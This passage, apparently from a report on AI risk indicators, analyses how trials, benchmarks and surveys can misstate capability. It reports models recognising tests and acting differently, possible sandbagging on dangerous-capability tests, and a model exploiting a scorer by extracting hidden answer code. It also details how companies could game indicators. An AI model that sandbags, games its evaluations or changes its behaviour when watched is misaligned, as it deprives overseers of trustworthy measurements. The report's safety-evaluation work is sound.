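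That result applies to tools that are now long out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who supplied more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the changes in task time, which the table converts into speeds. A value of 1 means that AI made no difference.

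| Trial | Programmers | Speed with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
| Late 2025, returning programmers | 10 | 1.22 | 0.92 to 1.61 |
| Late 2025, new programmers | 47 | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.18 |

Both later intervals include 1, so neither group shows a clear speed-up. But METR considers the estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speed-up, because many people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One programmer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made these problems worse. Other participants ran several AI agents at once and had trouble saying how long each task took. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) nevertheless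 concludes that the newer models speed programmers up materially.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI makes no difference to seven of them and cuts the other three to a fifth of the time, so the total falls from 20 hours to 15.2, a saving of 24 percent. If the programmer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is zero. The first trial had some of this bias. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The bias also grows as AI improves, because people become less willing to work without it, so a developer that relied on this design would underestimate the saving most when its models were most useful.

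METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to speed up the same model-training script. Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 on that one task. This design measures the gain from one model to the next, but not the total gain from AI. A developer could multiply the gains from successive comparisons, but the errors would also build up. If each comparison is uncertain by 20 percent and the errors are independent, a chain of four is uncertain by about 40 percent.

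### How far self-reports can be trusted

The programmers in the first trial believed their tasks took 80 percent of the usual time when they took 119 percent, so they overestimated their speed by about half. Nobody knows whether the error is the same for other people, tasks and models, so a developer can't correct survey answers by dividing them all by 1.5.

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's trial was finding a slowdown in a different group. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, gave the lowest estimates. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more measures.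 METR could check published work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

METR recommends that AI companies survey managers or productivity researchers instead of the people doing the work, and ask about value instead of speed. According to Infobae, METR treated informal polls of Anthropic's staff as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree. Two such polls should count as about one indicator, because the same enthusiasm could inflate both.

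### A null result in the laboratory

The wet-lab trial (one done with real biological materials) tested whether AI helps beginners with practical work that could also be used to make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

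Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favorable to AI about 76 percent of the time. That is a P value of 0.759, far above the usual significance cut-off of 0.05. If the developer's uplift indicator is "a trial finds a significant benefit", this result did not trigger it.

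The other results weakly suggest that AI helps. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, including growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded compared with 55.3 percent of the control group. The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 percent probability that AI helps at all. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less trust than a planned one.

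The two analyses don't contradict each other, because the trial was too small to detect a moderate benefit. Its planners expected 18.8 percent of the internet group to finish, almost three times the real figure. With so few completions, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of a significant result if AI doubled the odds of finishing, and 73 percent if it tripled them. Statisticians call this chance the trial's power. It is the trial's sensitivity to an effect of that size. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the likelihood ratio of a null result is therefore (1 − power)/0.95:

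| If AI really had this effect | Power | Likelihood ratio of "not significant" | A 20 percent prior becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds doubled (about 12 percent finish) | 36% | 0.67 | 14% |
| Odds tripled (about 17 percent finish) | 73% | 0.28 | 7% |

With 90 percent power, the planners' target, the ratio would have been 0.11. At 5 percent power, the test would reach significance no more often with the effect than without it, and the ratio would be one. A developer can therefore learn a fair amount about large effects from a null result, but little about moderate ones.

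The developer can learn more from the data than from the verdict. The exact counts, four against five, are slightly unfavorable to AI and give a likelihood ratio of 0.42 for doubled odds against no effect. The pooled estimate is more favorable to AI. If its logarithm roughly follows a bell curve and the model's starting assumptions had little influence, the likelihood ratio against no effect is about 1.7 for a 1.4-fold effect on a typical task, 0.9 for a twofold effect and 0.1 for a threefold effect. So the trial is weak evidence that AI helps somewhat, almost no evidence either way about a doubling, and fairly good evidence against a tripling. Whether it should reassure a developer depends on how much uplift the developer considers dangerous, which should be decided before the trial starts.

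These results come from mid-2025 models and beginners with four hours of training in using them. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyze, and those who used AI more heavily did no better at growing cells. More skilled users might have benefited more, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The treatment also changed during the trial, because OpenAI released GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and the AI group got access to it.

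### Why a slow, small trial holds up an all-of rule

The wet-lab trial began on June 26, 2025, and its paper appeared on February 18, 2026, nearly eight months later. At Anthropic's estimate of one doubling every four months, the tested models were almost two doublings behind the frontier by then. A developer that ran the trial itself would know the result sooner, but the laboratory work alone took eight weeks.

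A null result's likelihood ratio also moves closer to one as the trial ages. Suppose the current model is dangerous, but there is only a 50 percent chance that the model tested in the trial was dangerous too. The chance of a null result is then halfway between 64 and 95 percent, and the ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.84. The developer should make this correction before combining an old trial with a recent benchmark score.

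The damage to a counting rule can be seen by giving the uplift study (U) from the earlier example a sensitivity of 0.36 instead of 0.60. The benchmark index and the speed-up measure keep their sensitivities of 0.80 and 0.70, and the errors are independent:

| Rule | Sensitivity with U at 0.60 | Sensitivity with U at 0.36 |
|---|---|---|
| Any-of | 0.976 | 0.962 |
| Two-of-three | 0.788 | 0.697 |
| All-of | 0.336 | 0.202 |

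An all-of rule can't trigger until a trial gives a significant result, however strong the other evidence is. Even if both other indicators crossed their thresholds every time, the developer would need an average of 1/0.36, or 2.8, trials to get a significant result. Run one after another at eight months each, these would take about 22 months. Starting a new trial every quarter would cut the average wait to about 13 months, but no result would arrive in the first eight. Newer models would presumably have larger effects, which would shorten the wait somewhat.

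Larger trials would help, but by a standard approximation, detecting doubled odds with 90 percent power would take nearly 900 participants, almost six times as many as Hong and colleagues had. It seems better to count a significant trial as additional evidence without requiring one. A developer that does want an uplift study in an all-of rule could, for example, set the condition that the trial has not ruled out a dangerous amount of uplift. An imprecise trial would then satisfy the condition instead of blocking the shift.

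### Why coding gains shrink before release

Accurate indicators can also disagree, because they measure different things. METR (2026) distinguishes the speed-up on the tasks people did before they had AI, the speed-up on the tasks they choose once they have it, and the increase in the value of their work. Suppose a programmer splits an eight-hour day evenly between documents, which take an hour each, and code changes, which take five. AI then cuts the time for a code change to one hour. The old day's work (four documents and 0.8 of a code change) now takes 4.8 hours, so the speed-up is 1.67. If the programmer still splits the day evenly, the new day's work (four of each) would once have taken 24 hours, so the speed-up is 3. If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times code changes, it has risen by a factor of 2.24.

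For someone who divides their time sensibly, the value figure will usually lie between the other two. Records of AI use overstate it, since people use AI most where it saves the most time. METR (2026) had an AI judge estimate how long the work in 5,305 coding sessions by seven of its staff would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings were between 1.5 and 13 times. Some of the work was worth doing only because AI had made it quick, and METR regards the estimates as a soft upper limit on the real productivity gain.

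The gap between stages of work is larger still. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared people who adopted AI tools with similarly active programmers from the same week a year earlier. Their estimates for people who adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, are multiples of output without AI:

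| Stage of work | Output with AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 percent, while releases rose by only 30 percent. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose overall, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not increase. The study matched people who adopted AI with others instead of assigning AI use at random, so the groups may have differed in ways the matching missed. The data also leave out most software that companies build for internal use.

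Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by bottlenecks. Each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort, and neither can easily replace the other. A simplified version with equal weights is

$$Y=\left[\tfrac12 x^{\rho}+\tfrac12 h^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

where *x* is the output of the previous stage, *h* is human effort and σ measures how easily one can replace the other. Their estimate of σ is 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If the amount of code triples and human effort stays the same, the next stage produces 24 percent more. The stage after that produces only 10 percent more. Even unlimited code would raise the first of these figures to just 26 percent.

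Code review is one likely bottleneck. Centrum.cz's *AI píše o třetinu víc kódu. Jenže hotového softwaru nepřibývá* reports on a study of hundreds of software companies by Harvard's Fiona Chen and James Stratton. After introducing AI agents, the companies produced about 30 percent more code, but the number of completed tasks didn't change significantly, and the average review took 49 percent longer.

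### Which stage the signal should track

When the danger is that AI speeds up AI research, the signal should track the overall rate of research progress, which determines how soon the next dangerous capability arrives and so how long safety researchers have to prepare. The amount of code or number of pull requests is a poor substitute, because people can raise it by writing longer code or splitting their work into smaller pieces. Some have a reason to do this. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), for instance, describes a company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year.

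Kwa (2026) shows that the size of the speed-up at Anthropic depends on whether it is measured in code, researcher output, or overall research progress. Each contributor was merging eight times as much code as before 2025. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model implies that a researcher's output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.8. Progress also depends on compute, so Kwa raises that figure to the power 0.55, an estimate of how much labor matters, and gets an overall speed-up of about 1.8. Code and researcher output would therefore pass a threshold of "twice as fast", but overall progress would not. These are one person's estimates, and others at METR disagree with them. If AI-written code is 1.8 times as long as human code that does the same job, the researcher's gain falls to about 2.1.

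The overall rate is slow to measure, and it can rise suddenly when a bottleneck clears. In the simplified model, tripling the code raised final output by only 10 percent because human effort limited both later stages. If AI then tripled the capacity of those stages, final output would reach three times its original level without any further improvement in coding. A developer should therefore also measure how much of the limiting work, such as review or the choice of experiments, AI has taken over, and lower the threshold on the overall rate as that share grows. It shouldn't count code, pull requests and releases as separate indicators, because they are stages of one process, and a rule requiring all of them to reach a threshold wouldn't trigger until the slowest did.

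For biological misuse, the equivalent of a release is completing the whole sequence of steps, since an unfinished virus can't cause harm. But completions were so rare in the wet-lab trial that one or two more would have noticeably changed the comparison. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Those steps provide far more data and can show that beginners are getting further before many of them finish. A developer could use them to estimate the chance of completion, with a wide margin for the steps where people still get stuck, and set its threshold on that estimate.

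## Elicitation experiments: when every indicator reads low

Recruiting more people can make a small trial less noisy, but more testing doesn't help if every test fails to draw out the model's full ability. The elicitation gap is how much better a model can perform with the best available prompting, tools and compute than it does in a test. Testers tend to take the same shortcuts across tests, so the gap can lower many scores at once.

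### Why tests miss part of a model's ability

Testers cap the compute a model can use on each task because long runs are expensive. They often use a simple scaffold (the part of the harness that gives a model tools and manages its memory) and may try only a few prompts. A model trained to refuse harmful requests can score close to zero on a dangerous task it is able to do, so testers need a version without those safeguards, as in Hong and colleagues' wet-lab trial.

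Even a thorough test goes out of date as people find better ways to use the same model. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues reviewed such improvements, including tools, prompting methods, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning on generated data. For each one, they estimated how much extra training compute would have raised a model's score by the same amount. Most of the improvements were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. A developer that tests a model only once, before release, won't measure the gains from methods discovered later.

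### One model, two scores

The clearest recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses and published both results on the day the model launched. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness.

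The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. When a conversation grows long, it uses compaction, which replaces earlier parts with a summary. The two harnesses gave these scores at each level of reasoning effort:

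| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. The elicitation gap is 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort, so its size depends on the effort setting. The higher score also cost less to obtain, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

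People dispute the 99.9 percent as a measure of progress because many reports compared it with the 7.8 percent that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the like-for-like comparison as 62.7 percent against 7.8, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage mixed scores from the two harnesses. On a single harness, the gain between models was therefore 55 points instead of 92.

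OpenAI had already argued in July that the official harness understated its models. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent with a sixth as much output. OpenAI was testing its own model, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra support the general point.

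The Standard score is better for comparing companies or tracking a trend. The Provider Adapter score is closer to what a developer needs for judging whether a model has reached the danger level, because the developer's own researchers would use those features, and according to TNW any outside programmer can too. With a threshold at 80 percent, the same model would have triggered the signal under one harness and not the other. Even a harness suited to one provider may understate what a model can do. TNW also reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia, up from a score of 30.2 percent.

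### Larger token budgets

A test can also understate ability by stopping too early. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, describes an experiment with Irregular on models released up to November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, per attempt at its private hacking tasks. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used compaction or a similar method to help the models keep track of long runs. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Newer models gained more from the higher limit than older ones.

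These budgets are modest. An attempt at AISI's limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which an attacker could easily afford. Testing costs more because evaluators have to run many tasks several times each.

AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent with 50 million. That is 5.4 points per doubling, so the model would cross a 20 percent threshold at about 14 million tokens. Whether the signal fires would therefore depend on the token budget, which someone may have chosen to save money.

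AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July, extends the work to other fields and to the length of task a model can complete. When the token budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million, the length of hacking task that the best models could complete 80 percent of the time rose from about 2 hours to 14. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low cap cuts off the longest tasks first. No model could finish one simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

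A sevenfold gap is 2.8 doublings. AISI earlier estimated one doubling every 4.7 months with the small budget. At that rate, a developer that waited for a 14-hour result on the small-budget test would act about 13 months after the larger-budget test had shown the same result.

The gap is also growing. For models released over the past year, AISI finds that the trend is about 60 percent steeper with the larger budget. If the smaller-budget readings double every 4.7 months, the larger-budget readings double every 2.9 months. The ratio between them then doubles about every eight months, so a correction that was right last year would now be too small.

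Larger token budgets help on some tasks but not others. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25 percent, but on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, as it can by running code. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a cap on turns or a time limit can also produce a plateau, so a flat curve doesn't prove that a model has reached its limit.

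Even 50 million tokens may be too few for the hardest tasks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two simulated networks and found that performance did not plateau at the token budgets tested. Claude Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens. Such scores are lower bounds on a model's capability, and a developer should record them that way.

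### When a model recognizes the test

Models increasingly notice when they are being tested, and this can change what they do. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses this problem as one limit of the company's safety tests. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that each generation of models is better at spotting artificial data and inconsistent tool responses, so its tests may overestimate or underestimate how often a model will misbehave in real use.

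*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study by two OpenAI researchers, compares how six models behaved in a test of whether AI agents respect warnings and in similar situations during real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, although one might expect models to behave better when they know they are being tested. Infobae reports that the models' written reasoning mentioned a test in 57 to 84 percent of test cases and in 5 to 24 percent of real ones.

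A model's belief about the purpose of the test seems to have mattered more than whether it noticed the test. Attempts succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 percent of the time when it thought it was supposed to resist malicious instructions hidden in the task. When Hsu and Arnesen varied what they told the models, merely saying that it was a test made no significant difference, while naming the right or the wrong objective moved the success rate substantially in opposite directions. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and six models are a small sample.

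This was a test of behavior, so it doesn't show how far recognition lowers capability scores. A model could still do badly on a capability test because it misunderstands what the testers want. It could also hold back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic, in its 2026 risk report, considers sandbagging possible on tests of dangerous capabilities, either because a person tells the model to hold back or because the model chooses to. Anthropic also thinks its models may recognize tests more often than its researchers can detect. If a model recognizes all of a developer's tests and holds back on each, every indicator reads low.

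More realistic tests should help. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers give a new model the openings of real conversations, with identifying details removed, and have it write the next reply. OpenAI says this seems to significantly reduce the model's recognition that it is being tested. But the method finds risks that are already reasonably common in use, so it is less suited to a skill that hardly any user asks for.

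### Why more indicators don't average the gap away

Suppose a developer has three indicators with independent random errors. Call the standard deviation of one indicator's error one noise unit. The model's true capability is exactly at the threshold, but each indicator reads one unit too low on average. The table gives the probability that each rule fires:

| Rule | No bias | Every indicator one unit low |
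|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 0.500 | 0.159 |
| Average of three | 0.500 | 0.042 |
| Any-of | 0.875 | 0.404 |
| Two-of-three | 0.500 | 0.068 |
| All-of | 0.125 | 0.004 |

As in the earlier example of a constant bias, averaging shrinks only the noise. The bias stays at one unit, so the threshold is now 1.73 standard deviations above the average reading instead of one. With ten indicators, the average would cross the threshold less than once in a thousand rounds, so the developer would be confident in a wrong conclusion.

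The shared flaw in the earlier benchmark example hardly affected two-of-three, because each indicator's overall sensitivity stayed the same. Here every indicator is less sensitive than the developer believes, and a vote can't correct that. Any-of loses the least, but only because one of the readings may happen to be high. It would fire just as often, 40.4 percent of the time, if the tests were unbiased and the model really were one unit below the threshold. The readings are the same in both cases, so no way of combining them can reveal the bias. A developer needs outside information about how large the gap is.

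### Allowing for the gap

The easiest remedy is a safety margin, which means setting the threshold below the danger level. To catch a model exactly at the danger level 95 percent of the time, the developer in this example would need a margin of 2.64 units with one indicator, 1.95 with the average of three, and 1.30 with the average of thirty. One unit of each margin covers the bias, and adding indicators reduces only the remainder, which covers noise.

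A margin is easy to write into a policy, but it causes needless shifts if the gap is smaller than expected. In the hacking example, a developer worried about 14-hour tasks could act on a 2-hour reading from the 2.5-million-token test. If a larger budget added nothing for its model, the developer would shift about 13 months early. But if the ratio between the readings keeps doubling every eight months, the developer will have to keep widening the margin.

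A developer that already uses Bayesian fusion can treat the gap as one more unknown. Suppose experts think it averages μ, with a standard deviation of τ, and that it affects every indicator equally. If ȳ is the average of *n* readings, *T* is the danger level, σ is the noise in one reading, and the developer had no strong view beforehand about the model's capability *C*, then

$$P(C\ge T\mid \bar y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\bar y+\mu-T}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n}}\right)$$

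where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. Take readings that average half a unit below the danger level, with μ = 1 and τ = 0.5:

| Number of indicators | Probability of danger, ignoring the gap | Probability of danger, allowing for it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19% | 74% |
| 30 | 0.3% | 83% |

If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should shift research toward safety when the probability exceeds 25 percent, so allowing for the gap changes the decision. Adding indicators can't reduce the uncertainty below τ, which is appropriate when nobody knows the size of the bias. The method can also handle errors of uncertain direction, such as those from models that recognize tests, by using a larger τ even where nobody can justify a larger μ. Its weakness is that μ and τ may be guesses.

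Testers can instead fix the elicitation standard, keeping the budget and scaffold the same for every model, as ARC Prize does with its Standard harness and AISI did with its 2.5-million-token cap. AISI accepted that the cap understated ability, because without it the models succeeded too often for anyone to calculate a time horizon. A fixed standard makes models easier to compare, but it doesn't measure how far each one is from the danger level. It also understates the rate of progress when newer models gain more from better elicitation.

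Re-testing older models with better methods can replace some of the guesswork about μ and τ, as OpenAI did with Sol. But a correction from an older model may not fit a newer one. Sol gained 25 points from the two settings, which tripled its score. Adding 25 points to Astra's Standard score would have given a prediction of 88 percent, but ARC Prize measured 98.6 percent at the same effort setting. Tripling Astra's score would have given an impossible 188 percent. The comparison is rough because OpenAI tested on the public games, while ARC Prize used a set it keeps partly private. It still suggests that a developer should include its newest model in these experiments and treat a gap measured only on older models as a minimum.

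These remedies work best together. A cheap fixed test can run on every model and show the trend. A few runs with the developer's best harness and a large budget can measure the gap, which the developer can use to set the margin or the values of μ and τ. To choose the large budget, AISI recommends using the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It falls at first as more attempts succeed, then rises as the extra tokens go to runs that have little chance of succeeding. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible place to stop when estimating what an attacker could do economically. To find out whether the model can do the task at all, the developer should continue until the success rate stops rising.

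### Indicators that read high

Some indicators read too high instead, and self-reported speed-up is the best-documented case. The programmers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. One could argue that a developer with both kinds of indicator doesn't need to correct them, because the biases will cancel.

Opposite errors cancel only if their sizes match. Suppose two of the three indicators read one unit low and the third, a staff survey, reads one unit high. The average is still a third of a unit low, so for a model exactly at the danger level it fires 28 percent of the time instead of 50. The any-of rule fires 89 percent of the time for that model, but it also fires 16 percent of the time for a model two units below the danger level, almost always because of the survey.

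The better response is to correct each indicator in its own direction. If the developer lowers all three thresholds by one unit, the survey alone will fire half the time on that safer model, and any-of will give a false alarm 52 percent of the time. If it lowers the two test thresholds and raises the survey threshold, the false-alarm rate is 7 percent. For a model at the danger level, any-of then has a sensitivity of 0.875, the same as without bias. The developer can't be sure that the error METR measured applies to its own staff, so a survey should get a wide τ of its own and less weight than a test whose gap the developer has measured.

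## What changes when one indicator can be gamed

Gaming an indicator means deliberately changing its reading without changing the capability behind it, whereas the biases in staff surveys and low-budget tests are unintended. People who game an indicator push it in the direction that suits them, so a developer can often predict the direction of the error from the interests of whoever controls the indicator.

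### Who gains from a false reading

A company that wants to avoid moving people to safety research can lower its readings by testing with a small token budget or a poor scaffold. If it wants to impress customers, it can raise them by training on material close to the test questions. The same company may want a high score for its advertising and a low one on whatever triggers the shift. Staff who answer surveys can bias their answers in either direction, since some would lose their projects in a shift and others would welcome it. A model can also raise its own score by exploiting a fault in the scorer, or may lower it by underperforming on purpose.

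A company can game an indicator without making a false statement. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. A few companies could privately test many versions of a model and publish only the best result, and Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and differed only by chance, the best score would be about two standard deviations too high on average. With the benchmark index (B) from the earlier example, which has a false-alarm rate of 0.10, at least one of 27 harmless versions would cross the threshold 94 percent of the time. Real versions differ in quality, so a best score partly reflects real quality as well as chance.

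A company that wants to avoid the trigger can run B several times and report only the lowest reading. If it does this with five runs on a dangerous model, B fires only when all five cross the threshold. With independent errors, that happens 0.80⁵ = 33 percent of the time, and the sensitivity of the two-of-three rule drops from 0.788 to 0.57.

### One controlled indicator under the three rules

Now suppose that an interested party controls B completely, while the uplift study (U) and the speed-up measure (S) stay honest.

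| | Any-of | Two-of-three | All-of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, B honest | 0.976 | 0.788 | 0.336 |
| Sensitivity, B always silent | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0 |
| False-alarm rate, B honest | 0.273 | 0.026 | 0.00075 |
| False-alarm rate, B always fires | 1 | 0.193 | 0.0075 |

Anyone who controls a single indicator can block the signal under an all-of rule or trigger it at will under an any-of rule. A two-of-three rule prevents both, but it loses almost half its sensitivity when B doesn't fire, because U and S must then both fire (0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42).

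The earlier loss calculation shows which rule to choose. With a prior of 20 percent and a miss three times as bad as a false alarm, the average losses per round, in units of the loss from a needless shift, are:

| | Any-of | Two-of-three | All-of |
|---|---|---|---|
| B honest | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| B always silent | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| B always fires | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.35 |

The best rule therefore depends on which way the company wants to push B. If it wants to keep B from firing, any-of has the smallest loss. If it wants B to fire, two-of-three has the smallest loss, unless a miss is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm, in which case all-of does. A developer that isn't sure whether anyone is suppressing B should switch from two-of-three to any-of when it thinks the chance of suppression is above about 40 percent.

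The lowest loss is 0.23 in both of the bottom rows because in each case the developer does best by ignoring B and shifting research when U or S fires. Any-of does this when B never fires, and two-of-three does it when B always fires, since B already supplies one of the two required crossings.

### What a gamed reading is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. A reading that would appear whether or not the model is dangerous has a likelihood ratio of one, so it shouldn't change the probability of danger. If B hasn't been gamed, its failure to cross its threshold multiplies the odds of danger by 0.22, but if B would stay below the threshold regardless, the multiplier is 1. With a prior of 20 percent, this change raises the probability of danger from 19 to 51 percent when only U crosses, and from 10 to 33 percent when only S crosses. If a miss is three times as bad as a false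 alarm, the developer should act above 25 percent, so either crossing now justifies the shift.

Partial gaming weakens only one of B's two readings. Suppose a company suppresses half of B's crossings, equally often for safe and dangerous models. B's sensitivity falls to 0.40 and its false-alarm rate to 0.05, so a crossing still multiplies the odds by 8. Silence becomes much weaker evidence of safety, as its ratio rises from 0.22 to 0.63. If someone instead turns half of B's silences into crossings, again equally often for safe and dangerous models, silence keeps its ratio of 0.22 and the ratio for a crossing falls from 8 to 1.6. In both cases, the reading that the manipulator wanted to avoid keeps its full weight as evidence.

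This suggests that when a reluctant company runs a benchmark on itself, a reported crossing should count toward the shift, but the absence of one should not count against it. However, a crossing is weaker evidence of danger if the company suppresses readings mainly when it suspects danger. If it hides 90 percent of crossings for dangerous models and none for safe ones, B fires on 8 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones, so a crossing is very slight evidence of safety.

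### Caps and medians in a composite index

In a composite index, the damage from one false reading is the indicator's weight multiplied by how far someone can move it:

$$\Delta I = w_B\,\Delta x_B$$

B has the largest weight of the three indicators, so it is the most attractive one to game. A yes/no report limits the damage because it can only switch between zero and one, but a full reading has no such limit. A developer can add a limit by capping the reading at both ends. For example, it could raise any value of B below the typical reading for a safe model to that reading, and lower any value above the typical reading for a dangerous model to that reading.

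The developer could also put all three readings on a common scale, such as standard deviations above the typical safe reading, and compare the median with a threshold. The median is above the threshold exactly when at least two of the readings are, so this is a two-of-three vote with the same threshold on that scale for each indicator. Someone who controls B can move the median only within the range of the other two readings.

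The next table uses the earlier bell-curve assumption, and every threshold is set to give a false-alarm rate of 2.6 percent when B is not being gamed. "Held low" means two standard deviations below the typical safe reading, and "held high" means two above the typical dangerous reading.

| Combination | Sensitivity, B honest | Sensitivity, B held low | False-alarm rate, B held high |
|---|---|---|---|
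| Weighted index | 90% | 3% | 84% |
| Weighted index, B capped | 89% | 46% | 23% |
| Median | 80% | 44% | 18% |

The cap lowers sensitivity by about one percentage point when everyone is honest and prevents most of the damage when they aren't, but the developer has to know which indicator to cap. A median lowers sensitivity by about ten points but protects against the gaming of any one of the three indicators. Neither method helps if the same party controls two of the three, and a median needs five indicators to withstand two false ones.

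### When the model exploits the scorer

METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how far exploitation by a model can move a single indicator. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software task that Sol could complete half the time. It detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run on the same simple harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR scores these attempts:

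| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

A developer with a threshold of 40 hours would shift research under either of the other methods but not under the standard one. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months.

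No way of scoring the attempts is clearly right. Counting them as failures may understate Sol's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks without exploiting the test. Counting them as successes gives credit for finding faults in the test, which is a different skill, though possibly a dangerous one. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI.

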